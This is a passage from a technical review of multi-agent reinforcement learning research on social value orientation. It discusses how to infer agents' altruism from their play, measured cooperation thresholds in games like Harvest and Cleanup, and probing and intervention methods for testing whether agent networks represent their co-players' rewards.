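If the observer sees the agent in only one group, several combinations of λ and the agent's own rewards can explain the same behaviour. Observing it in a second group with different members can rule some of them out. For example, the cleaner could be moved to a group whose members get no reward from apples. If it keeps cleaning, it probably gets reward from the cleaning itself. If it stops, it was probably cleaning because the others benefited.

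Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. An observer who watches each of n + 1 agents play an n-player game in two different groups can recover each agent's λ exactly, and its own rewards up to an added constant. The two groups must differ enough in how the other members' behaviour affects the consequences of the agent's actions. Formally, a matrix built from the agent's transition probabilities in the two groups must have rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states in the game. In the best case, three groups are enough to cover all the agents.

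The proof starts by assuming that the observer has the wrong λ for one agent. The observer's model could then match the agent's behaviour only if something else in the model compensated for the error. Changing the agent's own rewards doesn't work, because the two groups would need different corrections and the agent's own rewards are the same in both. Changing the co-players' rewards doesn't work either, because the model would then mispredict their behaviour.

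The result depends on several assumptions:

- Agents know each other's own rewards.
- An agent is equally altruistic toward everyone.
- An agent's own reward depends only on the state of the game and its own action.
- The rules treat all players alike.
- The agents have settled into an equilibrium in which each chooses better actions more often, with the same known β for everyone.

The second assumption makes the extra groups useful. If an agent could care about one partner and not another, its behaviour in one group would be much weaker evidence about its motives in another.

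The shared β also helps the observer distinguish how much an agent values its partner's reward from how much the partner enjoys apples. An agent that gives up its apple for a partner might value the partner's reward twice as much as its own, or it might value the two equally while the partner enjoys apples twice as much as it does. If all agents are equally consistent, the observer can judge how much the partner wants apples from how reliably the partner goes for them.

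The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action. Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods for limited data. The main method infers how the agents probably play, then looks for rewards under which each agent's play would be close to the best response to the others. The more direct method, which took about 16 times as long, calculates the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and compares it with the recorded play. The table shows the errors in λ; random guessing has an expected error of 1. The total amount of data was the same whether it came from one group or several.

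| Test | Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random three-player games | Main | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Random three-player games | Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Two-player cooking game | Main | 0.008 | 0.076 |

The main method did much better with data from several groups than from one. The direct method did almost as well with one group as with several, perhaps because its prior assumptions about rewards filled the gaps in the data, but it was less robust in four-player games. Estimates also got worse when the agents played almost at random or almost without mistakes. The case of agents that make almost no mistakes resembles that of the 30° and 90° agents, which both share every time.

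The cooking game also shows that an observer who confuses tastes with altruism can build a partner that doesn't help. Three chefs worked in pairs. One wanted to cook, one wanted to deliver soup and one wanted to do both, and all were either selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0 (angles between −14° and 0°). Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards and built artificial partners, choosing how much weight the partners gave to those rewards. With the main method and all three pairs, more altruistic partners made the chefs better off, as intended. With an existing method that used a single pair, raising the partner's altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes left the chef worse off, because the partner was working toward something the chef didn't want.

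For SVO agents, this problem is partly solved because the experimenter knows that an apple is worth 1 point. The populations trained toward target angles also played in random groups of five, which gives the kind of data the theorem requires. But no value of λ reproduces the target-angle reward, so the model fits only agents trained on a weighted sum. Scale is another obstacle. The cooking game had 3,420 states, all visible to both players, whereas Cleanup has far more states and shows each agent only part of the map. *MA-UITD* (2026) proposes a way to infer each agent's reward from recordings of joint play alone, without the repeated training inside the game that some earlier methods need.

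### The angle a game requires

The 26.6° threshold follows from the payoffs of the take-or-share game. Nobody can calculate a threshold for Cleanup or Harvest from the rules, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured it by training agents. The study used reward exchange, the version of the weighted sum in which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward. A game's self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate. For take or share it is two thirds, which is equivalent to 26.6° because tan θ = (1 − s)/s.

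Willis and colleagues first trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one player and adding more until there were seven. In Harvest, groups of up to four harvested the apples sustainably, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. The researchers then lowered s in steps and kept training the same agents. They started with selfish agents because agents that abandon selfish play must have a strong incentive to cooperate. The table gives the group's total return at the steps around the threshold, averaged over five runs, with s converted into angles.

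| s | Angle | Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 50° | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 63° | 295 | 3646 |
| 0.29 | 67° | 540 | 4173 |
| 0.25 | 72° | 510 | 4613 |
| 0.22 | 74° | 524 | 4289 |
| 0.18 | 77° | | 4313 |

In Harvest, the agents began to cooperate fully between 63° and 67°. In Clean Up, Willis and colleagues put the change between 67° and 72°, but they used a lenient statistical cutoff (p < 0.1). With the usual 0.05, groups at 67° would also have counted as fully cooperative.

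An agent at 50° would share in the take-or-share game, but groups at 50° did badly in Harvest. This difference is partly due to the number of players. With six co-players, an agent at 67° values one co-player's apple only 0.4 times as much as its own. Calling agents prosocial whenever they cooperate would therefore apply a different standard in each game.

The threshold also depends on the agents' earlier training. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, groups learned to cooperate even with s slightly above the measured level, though more slowly. Two groups with the same angle could therefore behave differently if their training histories differ.

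Cleaning the river was a poor sign of cooperation because selfish and cooperative agents generally both did it, though the cooperative ones started when the water was less polluted. Before training with reward exchange, three of the seven agents in one recorded group cleaned at the start of each episode, left when apples appeared and came back only when no more were growing. After the training, one of those three cleaned full time and ate nothing.

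In Externality Mushrooms, reward exchange didn't raise the group's return. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones, which reward everybody, later benefits when its co-players eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent does better this way in the long run, but the agents learned this only when Willis and colleagues added players gradually. This complicates the earlier finding that agents with high SVO angles ate more green mushrooms, because a selfish agent that has learned to plan further ahead could also eat more of them.

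### What a high score measures

The organisers of a contest based on Melting Pot tested agents from 23 teams in 51 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen, with unfamiliar co-players. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated a profile of prosocial abilities for each entry to check whether the winners were the most cooperative agents.

The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it called for, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels, dropping duplicates and any that weren't associated with lower scores. Their model gives each entry an ability for each label and a base chance of doing well when a label is absent. It calculates the expected score by multiplying seven numbers, one per label, which are the entry's ability if the label applies and its base chance if it doesn't.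 An entry with a base chance of 0.95 would score 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario with no labels. If its ability for reciprocity were 0.8, it would score about 0.59 in a scenario labelled only with reciprocity.

High-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that didn't call for these forms of cooperation. Some also had strong prosocial abilities, but several lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. The contest's winner used hand-written rules for particular environments. Tešić and colleagues suspect that other leading teams also specialised in situations where cooperation brought little advantage.

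These profiles are fairly rough. Some labels applied to only a few scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues left out several entries because the model predicted their scores so poorly. The abilities also come entirely from scores, not from what the agents did. An entry with a high ability for reciprocity earned a lot where reciprocity was supposed to matter. A selfish agent that had learned to return favours could do that as well as a prosocial one, so the profile measures something closer to social skill than to orientation.

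### Judgements by human players

People quickly form impressions of agents' motives, as they do of each other's. In their 2022 experiments, McKee and colleagues had 501 people play Coins with agents trained at 0° or 45°. To vary skill separately from orientation, they made half the agents choose a random action half the time. After each one-minute episode, participants rated how warm and well-intentioned the agent was, and how competent and intelligent it was.

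Participants rated the 45° agents as much warmer. Random actions made agents seem less competent, but this effect was smaller. Participants described the selfish agents with some anger, calling one "hateful and mean", and several felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial ones.

Warmth also predicted which agents people wanted to play with. In the last of the three studies, each of 301 participants played one episode and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Ratings of warmth and competence explained about 24% of the variation in this choice, compared with 10% for the participant's own score. Each additional point of warmth on the five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing to play with the agent again.

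Participants didn't prefer more competent agents. In the first two studies, they even preferred the selfish agent that often acted at random to the one that didn't, presumably because the random one was worse at taking their coins.

The ratings show that people can tell a 0° agent from a 45° one in Coins after a minute of play. This was easy because the selfish agents took coins of either colour, while the prosocial ones learned to leave the other player's coins alone. As in take or share, the threshold for leaving them is 26.6°, so a well-trained agent at 30° would also leave them and would probably seem just as warm as one at 45°.

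## What an orientation should change inside the network

Well-trained agents at 30° and 45° behave alike in Coins, but their critics should differ because each has learned to predict a different mixture of the two players' rewards. The reward formula determines the size of this difference, so it can be calculated in advance. For agents trained toward a target angle, the same reasoning sometimes leads to the opposite prediction.

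### What the critic learns to predict

In the Coins agents of McKee and colleagues, the program computes the weighted sum first and passes only the result to the critic. The critic therefore never receives the two players' rewards separately. It learns to forecast a discounted total of weighted sums. Since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, an accurate critic's output, as long as everyone's policy stays fixed, is

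prediction = cos θ × own future reward + sin θ × co-players' mean future reward

If the agent's own future reward is the same in two situations but the co-players' is 1 point higher in the second, the first term doesn't change and the prediction rises by sin θ.

| Assigned orientation | Rise if co-players gain 1 point | Rise if the agent gains 1 point | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | −0.26 | 0.97 | −0.27 |
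| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 75° | 0.97 | 0.26 | 3.73 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | – |

(With four co-players, a point for just one of them counts a quarter as much.)

The ratio in the last column is the tangent of the angle. It is safer to compare than the raw rises because dividing one rise by the other removes the critic's scale. Madhushani and colleagues trained their agents with PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets by their running average and spread. This compresses the critic's outputs more when an agent's rewards vary a lot, so a small raw rise could reflect the scaling rather than the orientation.

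It is hard to keep the agent's own expected future reward the same while changing the co-player's. Suppose that in Coins a coin of the co-player's colour appears near the co-player, and a 0° agent has a 20% chance of reaching it first. If the agent gets the coin, it gains 1 point and the co-player loses 2. Otherwise the co-player gains 1. On average, the agent gains 0.2 points and the co-player gains 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. An accurate selfish critic's estimate therefore rises by half a point for each point the co-player can expect to gain. A researcher who ignored the agent's own chance at the coin would conclude that its orientation was about 30°.

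The prediction also assumes that the critic has enough information to predict when the co-players are about to do well. If the relevant coins are out of view and the agent has no memory of them, its critic should respond weakly at any angle. If the social preference enters only through the policy update, as in some agents of Mohamed and colleagues, the critic's target is the agent's own reward, so the predicted rise is zero however prosocial the agent is.

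### When a prosocial critic should fall

Under the target-angle reward, a prosocial agent's critic can give a lower value estimate when its co-players gain. With the HarvestPatch weight of 0.2, an agent with 2 points and a 45° target loses 0.06 in reward when its co-players' average rises from 2 to 4.

The table extends this to other targets. The agent's own reward is always 2, and the first column gives its co-players' average reward. The calculation ignores the smoothing over time.

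| Co-players' mean | Target 0° | Target 45° | Target 75° | Target 90° | Weighted sum at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.84 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 1.73 | 1.89 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 7.07 |
| 16 | 1.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 12.73 |

Of these four targets, only 90° gives a reward that always rises with the co-players' average.

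The differences are small compared with those in the last column, but the penalty applies on every step. Suppose an agent with a 45° target eats an apple every ten steps, and the discount is 1% per step. If its co-players eat at the same rate, its critic should predict about 10. If they eat twice as fast and keep doing so, the penalty of 0.064 per step adds up to 6.4, and the critic should predict only about 3.6. For a weighted-sum agent at 45°, the same change should raise the critic's prediction from 14.1 to 21.2.

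A test on these agents has to include co-players who are worse off than the agent as well as ones who are better off, or it could miss the effect of a target angle altogether. When the co-players' rewards go from 2 to 4, the observed angle moves 18.4° further from both a 45° target and a 0° target, so both critics' value estimates should fall by the same amount. The two agents differ when the co-players start with less than the agent. If the co-players' rewards go from 1 to 2, the 45° agent's reward rises and the 0° agent's falls.

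The two rewards also make different information useful. The penalty depends on running totals that fade slowly, so the co-players' recent rewards help to predict the next penalties even if they will never eat again. Madhushani and colleagues used no smoothing, so the co-players' past is useful to their critics only for predicting what will happen next.

An average forecast isn't enough for the target-angle critic either. Suppose the agent has 2 points and its co-players' average is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The expected average is 2, which would mean no penalty at a 45° target, but the actual penalty is 0.16 if the co-players average 0 and 0.06 if they average 4, for a mean of 0.11. Mohamed and colleagues make the same point about inequity aversion. A probe for the co-players' expected reward could therefore miss some of what this critic needs.

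### Selfish agents have the information too

A probe might predict the co-players' future rewards as accurately from a 0° agent's hidden state as from a 75° agent's, since selfish agents also benefit from keeping track of others.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a closely related idea. They trained a recurrent network to compress an agent's observations and previous actions into a short list of numbers, using only the prediction of the agent's own future rewards as the training goal. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on 1,600 episodes to identify the opponent from those numbers. On 400 other episodes, the classifier did well above chance in all three games tested: a small poker game, a predator–prey game and a food-gathering game.

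The baseline was the same classifier run on an untrained encoder with random weights. The classifier did better with the trained encoder in every game. In the poker game, it stayed near chance with the untrained encoder, so almost all of the information about the opponent there came from learning to predict the agent's own reward.

The classifier identified which opponent the agent was facing, not how well that opponent was doing. The two are related, since a strong opponent usually earns more, but a network could distinguish opponents by how they move without containing anything useful about their rewards. The experiment makes it likely that a selfish agent's hidden state contains some information about its co-players, but doesn't show how much of that information concerns their outcomes.

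Agents can also learn to infer a co-player's strategy during play without any social term in their reward. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that played half their episodes with other learning agents and half with simple strategies drawn at random learned to cooperate. Agents ended up defecting if they met only other learners or were told which co-player they faced. Cooperation apparently depended on having to infer the co-player's strategy from its behaviour in the episode.

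Both main SVO studies used contrastive predictive coding as an extra training task, which may also lead the network to keep track of co-players, whatever the agent's SVO angle. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), which studied agents with a similar network, gave this task a coefficient of 10 in the training objective, so the task could shape the hidden state considerably.

A difference in probe accuracy between selfish and prosocial agents would be more informative than high accuracy in either group, but the thresholds for Stag Hunt and Chicken suggest that either group could score higher.

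### Having, weighing and using information

Saying that an agent "represents its co-players' outcomes" could mean any of three things, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Expected result for a 0° weighted-sum agent |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state contains information about co-players' rewards | Train a probe | Often positive |
| The critic weighs those rewards | Change co-players' prospects and keep the agent's own the same | No change in the prediction |
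| The policy acts on the information | Alter the information in the hidden state during play | A change only where co-players affect the agent's own reward |

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) separated having information about a partner's energy from giving that energy weight in the reward. One agent, the Possessor, had food, and on each step it could eat or pass food to a Partner that had no other source. A well-fed agent had a 10% chance of running low on each step, and the episode ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row. The Possessor was rewarded for keeping its own energy up. In some conditions its reward also included the Partner's energy at half the weight of its own, the same ratio as a weighted sum with an orientation angle of 26.6°.

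| Possessor observes Partner's energy | Partner's energy counts in the reward | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | Passed food often, including when the Partner didn't need it |
| Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was low |

The Possessor in the second row didn't help, but it received the Partner's state as an input, so a probe could probably read that state from the agent's hidden state. The Possessor in the third row helped but had to guess the Partner's state. If it last passed food five steps ago, the chance that the Partner is still well fed is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and a memory of its own actions can't give it a better estimate. A probe for the Partner's energy would therefore probably work better on the selfish agent than on the helpful one.

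*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its agents choose actions with an explicit formula. One component predicts what the opponent will do, and the opponent's payoff is weighted by λ and the agent's own by 1 − λ. With λ at zero, letting the agent learn about its opponent added almost no cooperation. The agents kept cooperating when both had a high enough λ, but when only one had a high λ, the other exploited it.

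The payoffs were those Madhushani and colleagues used, so the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator in a single round is also 34°, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4.

Albarracin and colleagues built prediction and weight as separate parts, so their result can't show whether a trained network would keep the two separate. Despite their result, prediction can lead to cooperation on its own, since the agents that had to infer their co-players' strategies learned to cooperate. Whether it does evidently depends on the training partners and the way the agents learn.

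Testing the third claim, that the policy acts on the information, requires an intervention. In McKee and colleagues' 2020 agents, part of the intervention's effect can be calculated from the weights, because the policy and the critic are both linear readouts of the hidden state. Suppose a probe finds a direction in the hidden state that goes with higher rewards for the co-players. A push of a given size along that direction always changes the critic's output by the same amount. It also has a fixed effect on the policy's preference for one action over another, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the push raises the critic's output by 0.5 but leaves the preference for cleaning over walking to the orchard unchanged, then on that step the direction affects the critic's output but not the choice between those two actions.

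The push could still affect later steps, since the LSTM carries its output forward. The researcher has to let the agent keep playing to check this. In the agents of Madhushani and colleagues, separate layers connect the hidden state to each output, so the effect of a push depends on the hidden state it is applied to, and no single calculation covers every case. Those layers could also combine separate forecasts of the agent's and its co-players' rewards, or extract a forecast that a linear probe on the hidden state would miss.

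*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) used interventions to find out what agents in Melting Pot games depend on. An extra training term made part of each network predict a chosen set of concepts, which the experimenter could then alter inside the network during play. If performance dropped, the policy had been relying on the altered concept, and the size of the drop helped to distinguish agents that coordinated from agents that acted independently. Because training puts the concepts into these networks, finding them there is expected, and only the intervention tests whether the policy uses them. The extra term also changes the network, and an ordinary SVO agent might never have formed those concepts.

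A probe on a shared hidden state also can't show whether the information it finds serves the policy or the critic. Separate networks would help. In a LessWrong post, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues studied game-playing agents with separate policy and critic networks, and trained probes on both to read how good a situation was for the agent. They didn't measure how closely the probes matched the actual rewards, so their work is more useful as a precedent for the method than for its results. Applying the method to SVO agents would test whether any information about the co-players' rewards reaches a network that only has to choose actions.

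### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have probed agents trained with either form of the SVO reward for information about their co-players' outcomes, or to have intervened on that information.

The gap extends beyond SVO. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in their field. They recommend borrowing tools from research on image and language models, including probes to track what agents learn during training, methods for isolating the part of a shared network that serves the policy, and changes to activations that might make agents more cooperative. They also warn that these tools can produce convincing but false explanations, since there is no known correct explanation to check them against. A comparison of selfish and prosocial agents would be especially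 prone to this problem, because the two types differ in many ways besides their rewards.

### What a fair comparison would need

What an agent sees depends on what it does, since cleaning keeps it near the river and eating keeps it near the apples. If each agent generated its own data, a probe might do better on one of them just because co-players were more often in view. Every network should therefore receive the same recorded episodes, seen from the same player's position, with the LSTM running from the first step. The recordings should come from several kinds of group, because a selfish agent may never have seen a flourishing orchard, and a hidden state can be uninformative about an unfamiliar scene for reasons unrelated to orientation.

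Recordings suit the first claim better than the second, because a critic predicts what will happen if its own agent keeps playing, whereas the recorded future came from some other agent's choices. To test the critic, a researcher could save the game at some point and make two versions that differ only in how much reward the co-players can expect, for instance by adding apples in an orchard that the agent can't enter. Each agent would then play on from both versions many times, to confirm that its own average reward is the same in both. All the agents, including the selfish ones, would also need to have trained with the closed orchard. Otherwise a critic might ignore the extra apples only because it had never learned what they lead to.

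Keeping the agent's own reward fixed in a probe means measuring how well the hidden state predicts co-players' rewards among moments when the agent's own future reward is about the same. Otherwise, a probe in Cleanup might only be detecting the state of the river.

Untrained networks with the same architecture give the baseline, as in the opponent-naming experiment. Training some agents at each angle without the contrastive predictive coding task would also be useful. If selfish and prosocial agents look alike when trained with the task but different when trained without it, the task was hiding an effect of the reward.

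The number of independent training runs limits what anyone could conclude from the existing designs. Madhushani and colleagues trained three groups per game, each with one agent at every angle. Even if orientation made no difference, the 75° agent's hidden state would reveal more about its co-players than the 0° agent's in all three groups, or less in all three, a quarter of the time. McKee and colleagues had four uniform populations at each angle. If orientation made no difference, all four populations at 90° would score above all four at 0°, or all four below, about 3% of the time. The 30 agents in a population don't count as 30 separate tests, because they learned from playing with each other.

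The analysis should group the agents twice, by assigned angle and by behaviour. Grouping by angle tests the effect of the reward, but agents with the same angle can turn out to be givers or takers. Grouping by behaviour needs a better criterion than whether an agent helps, since a selfish agent may help when it gives up nothing by doing so. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* suggests measuring how little an agent's helping depends on what it gives up. An agent that keeps cleaning as the apples it gives up become more valuable belongs in a different group from one that stops at the first increase in their value.

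A probe's result shouldn't count if it only finds what an agent receives as an input, such as the orientation matrix of Baker's agents or the smoothed rewards of every player that the agents in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* observed.

A classifier that sorts hidden states into "selfish" and "prosocial" could mislead even when the angle isn't an input. Two networks that start from different random weights arrange their activations differently, so a classifier can usually tell them apart even if they have the same angle, and there is no reason to expect it to work on a third network. The comparison should use quantities that mean the same thing in every network, such as how much a probe improves on its untrained baseline, or the critic's response to co-players' rewards divided by its response to the agent's own.

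## Networks that represent their partners

Several research teams have found information about other agents inside trained networks. None of them used SVO rewards, so their studies can't show whether a prosocial agent represents its co-players differently from a selfish one. They do show that when an agent benefits from tracking a partner, its network mostly learns where the partner is, where it is heading or what it is about to do, and very little about how well the partner is doing.

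### Where a partner is heading

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash et al., 2018), an early study of this kind, trains three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. At each step, all three agents receive the same reward, which is higher when every landmark has an agent close to it and lower when agents collide. Each agent sees its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, but it is not told which landmark another agent is heading for.

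After training, Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they trained a linear probe to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. Using the first of the network's two hidden layers, the probe was right 50–70% of the time on new episodes, compared with 33% for guessing, and it beat chance from the first step. It was less accurate using the second hidden layer or the raw observations, and no better than chance using the agent's actions.

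Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents learn to model each other's intentions, but the lower end of the 50–70% range could come from a network that represents only its own agent's destination. If the three agents always end up at different landmarks, knowing one agent's destination rules out one of the three landmarks for each of the others, and a probe that guesses between the remaining two is right half the time.

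It is also unclear how much of the hidden layers' improvement over raw observations came from learning. A linear probe can't work out from 14 raw numbers which agent is nearest to which landmark, but a layer of 128 nonlinear units makes that kind of calculation easier even if its weights are random. Matiisen and colleagues compared the hidden layers with the observations, the actions and random noise, but not with an untrained network.

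This game can't show whether the agents represent each other's outcomes, even if they represent each other's destinations. All three agents receive the same reward, so a probe for a partner's reward would be reading the agent's own.

With the standard training method, the agents had little need to keep track of each other. In one run, agent 3 ended up at landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, so a probe could predict its destination by always giving the same answer. To get a meaningful test, Matiisen and colleagues had to shuffle the order of the agents in each training episode, which stopped them from settling into fixed habits.

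They also paired agents from the standard training with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks. When the partners left landmark 3 free for agent 3, the group covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes. When the partners left one of the other landmarks free, the group covered all three in 5% of episodes or fewer, although agent 3 only had to notice which landmark was free.

Agents can cooperate without seeing each other. In a chase game from *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, three pursuers try to catch an evader. A capture earns 50 points, and every step without one subtracts 0.1. In one version, each pursuer saw only itself and the evader. The pursuers still coordinated by taking fixed roles, such as one always approaching from the left and another from the right. Their networks could contain only as much about their partners' positions as could be inferred from the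 evader's dodging.

Fixed roles worked when the pursuers were about as fast as the evader, but failed when they moved at 80% of its speed or less. Pursuers that could see each other still caught the evader when moving at half its speed. Tracking a partner therefore becomes useful when the task is hard enough, or the partners varied enough, that habits no longer work. Agents in the SVO populations that played in random groups of five stood to gain more from tracking their co-players than agents that always trained with the same two partners.

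### Where other cars will be

Even a selfish driver has reason to predict what other cars will do. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for such predictions in three driving models. Two of them learned from recorded traffic, so they had no reward. The third learned by reinforcement in a simulator. Jeon and colleagues judged its driving by its progress toward its own goal and by how often it hit another vehicle or left the road, but not by other drivers' progress.

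The probe predicted which of 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, a nearby vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. It performed better with the models' internal activations than with their raw inputs. For the model that imitated human drivers, the gain was largest in easy cases such as driving straight, and much smaller for turns.

With more training data, the imitation model's activations carried more information about vehicles that would be close a second later and less about distant ones. Among the close vehicles, they carried no more information about those approaching than about those moving away. Before a collision, the signal for the area around the car became clear only in the last second, which Jeon and colleagues consider too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement learning model showed a similar pattern, but it rarely crashed, so there was less data.

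When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other traffic, the models left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving should have become easier. The models may have been using other cars as a sign of where the road went. If an experimenter found that an SVO agent's choices depended on its co-players' positions, they would also have to consider whether the agent was using those positions as a cue to something else in the environment.

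Jeon and colleagues then changed the predictions. They added their probe's direction for a particular future position to the model's early activations for one surrounding vehicle. A second probe, on a later layer, read out the model's plan for its own car. In some scenes they made the other vehicle appear about to cross the car's path, and in others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

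| Model | Scenes | Scenes in which the decoded plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 59 | 36 (61%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 58 | 37 (64%) |
| Prediction of many vehicles' paths | 64 | 40 (63%) |

In many of these scenes, the new plan steered around the other vehicle or slowed down for it. This is evidence that a model's predictions about others feed into its plan. But a probe decoded this plan, and the car might not have driven that way. The percentages would also be more informative if compared with the results of equally large pushes in random directions.

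A car that swerves because it expects a collision may only be protecting itself. Testing whether a driving agent gives weight to other drivers requires a case in which the other driver loses and the agent doesn't. For example, the experimenter could alter the agent's prediction so that the other vehicle is stuck behind a parked lorry, with no risk of a crash. A selfish driver would have no reason to let it out. This would be a good test for vehicles like those of Peng and colleagues that received their SVO angle as an input.

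### Waiting for a partner

The most detailed study of a cooperative task is by Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. Two agents are on an 8 × 8 grid, separated by a barrier down the middle. Each has a "nose-poke" port at one end of its half and a water port at the other. If both agents enter their nose-poke ports within two steps of each other, each earns 2 points, and 2 more when it reaches its water port. An agent loses half a point for a poke that its partner doesn't match, and 0.1 for each ordinary step. The ports move after every success, so the agents can't rely on a fixed route or rhythm.

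Jiang and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, first on a solo version of the task, in which each agent earned reward for poking and drinking alone, and then on the joint version. The agents could see each other in both. Hiding the partner did not affect performance in the solo version but greatly reduced successes in the joint version. Agents that never saw their partner during training learned to drink alone but not to cooperate.

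The agents also learned to wait when they were ahead, pausing or backing up until both were about equally far from their own ports. This requires information about the partner's distance from its port, which the agent's network can store in its 256 recurrent units.

Jiang and colleagues calculated how much of this activity the two agents' positions could explain together, then scrambled the partner's position in time and calculated it again. The difference is the part that only the partner's position explains. Coordinated agents approach their ports together, so without this step, a unit that follows the agent's own position would also seem to follow the partner's.

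The partner's share was larger after joint training than after solo training. The agents had the same view of each other in both phases, so what they could see doesn't explain the difference alone. They had also trained for longer by the end of the joint phase, but it is hard to see why more practice at drinking alone would make a network follow its partner.

Some units responded to combinations of the two distances. "Hold" units were most active when the agent was near its port and the partner was far from its own. "Proceed" units were most active when both were near. Both types were more common after the joint training. Jiang and colleagues set up to 40 of these units to zero and let the agents play:

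| Units removed | Number of pokes | Successes | Unmatched pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | fell by 73% | fewer | no increase |
| Hold | little change | fewer | more |
| Random | little change | little change | little change |

Random units had little effect even when Jiang and colleagues removed enough of them to match the others' share of the network's activity.

The result for hold units is more convincing than the result for proceed units. Without hold units, the agents poked roughly as often as before but more often at the wrong time, as we would expect if these units normally stopped an agent from poking while its partner was far away. The result for proceed units is harder to interpret, because agents that could no longer find the port would also poke less. Testing the damaged agents in the solo version would show whether they could still poke when no partner was needed.

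These agents' policy therefore uses information about the partner's position. But the agent's own reward is enough to explain why the network has this information, since an agent that ignores its partner earns almost nothing.

The critic's predictions fit this explanation, since a partner's poke helps a selfish agent only if the agent can match it in time. When the partner poked, the critic's value estimate rose if the agent was one or two steps from its own port. If the agent was three or more steps away, the estimate was no higher than in the solo version.

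A prosocial agent's critic would probably show the same pattern, because the partner gains nothing from an unmatched poke either. Each success gives each agent 4 points, so an agent trained on the weighted sum would earn 4(cos θ + sin θ), which is 4 points at 0°, 5.7 at 45° and 4 at 90°. A competitor at −45° would gain nothing. An agent at any angle from 0° to 90° therefore has good reason to learn to wait, and a selfish agent and an altruist could easily end up with similar hold units.

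The two agents' interests separate after a successful poke, when each goes to its own water port. The partner's drink is worth 2 points to the partner and nothing to the agent. An experimenter could keep the agent in one place, move the partner closer to its water and record the critic's estimate. At 45° it should rise because the partner's 2 points are nearer. At 0° any rise should come only from the partner being ready sooner for the next round.

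One of the control experiments could be adapted to test orientation. Jiang and colleagues gave one agent in each pair random rewards unrelated to poking. The other agent learned to poke, but the pairs never learned to coordinate. If the first agent received its partner's reward instead, it would be a 90° agent under the weighted sum and would have a reason to wait. Any hold units in its network would have developed without the agent earning anything for its own pokes.

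Jiang and colleagues first trained pairs of thirsty mice to poke within 0.75 seconds of each other, and 76% of pairs learned to do so more often than chance. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain with a role in social decisions, tracked the partner's position more strongly just before a joint poke than while the mice were drinking, when neither mouse depended on the other. Silencing the region for one second before a poke reduced the success rate, but silencing it afterwards did not affect the next attempts.

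The mice seem to have cooperated for the water. A mouse that had already drunk its fill poked much less, even though its partner then missed the reward. In another version, one mouse got water for every poke and its neighbour only for joint ones, and the neighbour's pokes matched the first mouse's no more often than chance. The first mouse may not have understood that its neighbour needed it to wait, so this doesn't prove it was indifferent. But the results suggest that mice, like the agents, coordinate when both gain from it.

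### Activity that two networks share

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, 2025) studied two networks together instead of searching one for information about the other. Two agents move around a 10 × 10 grid, and each sees only the 7 × 7 area around it. The "explorer" earns reward for visiting new squares, and the "chaser" for running into the explorer. Each trains only on its own rewards, and their interests mostly conflict.

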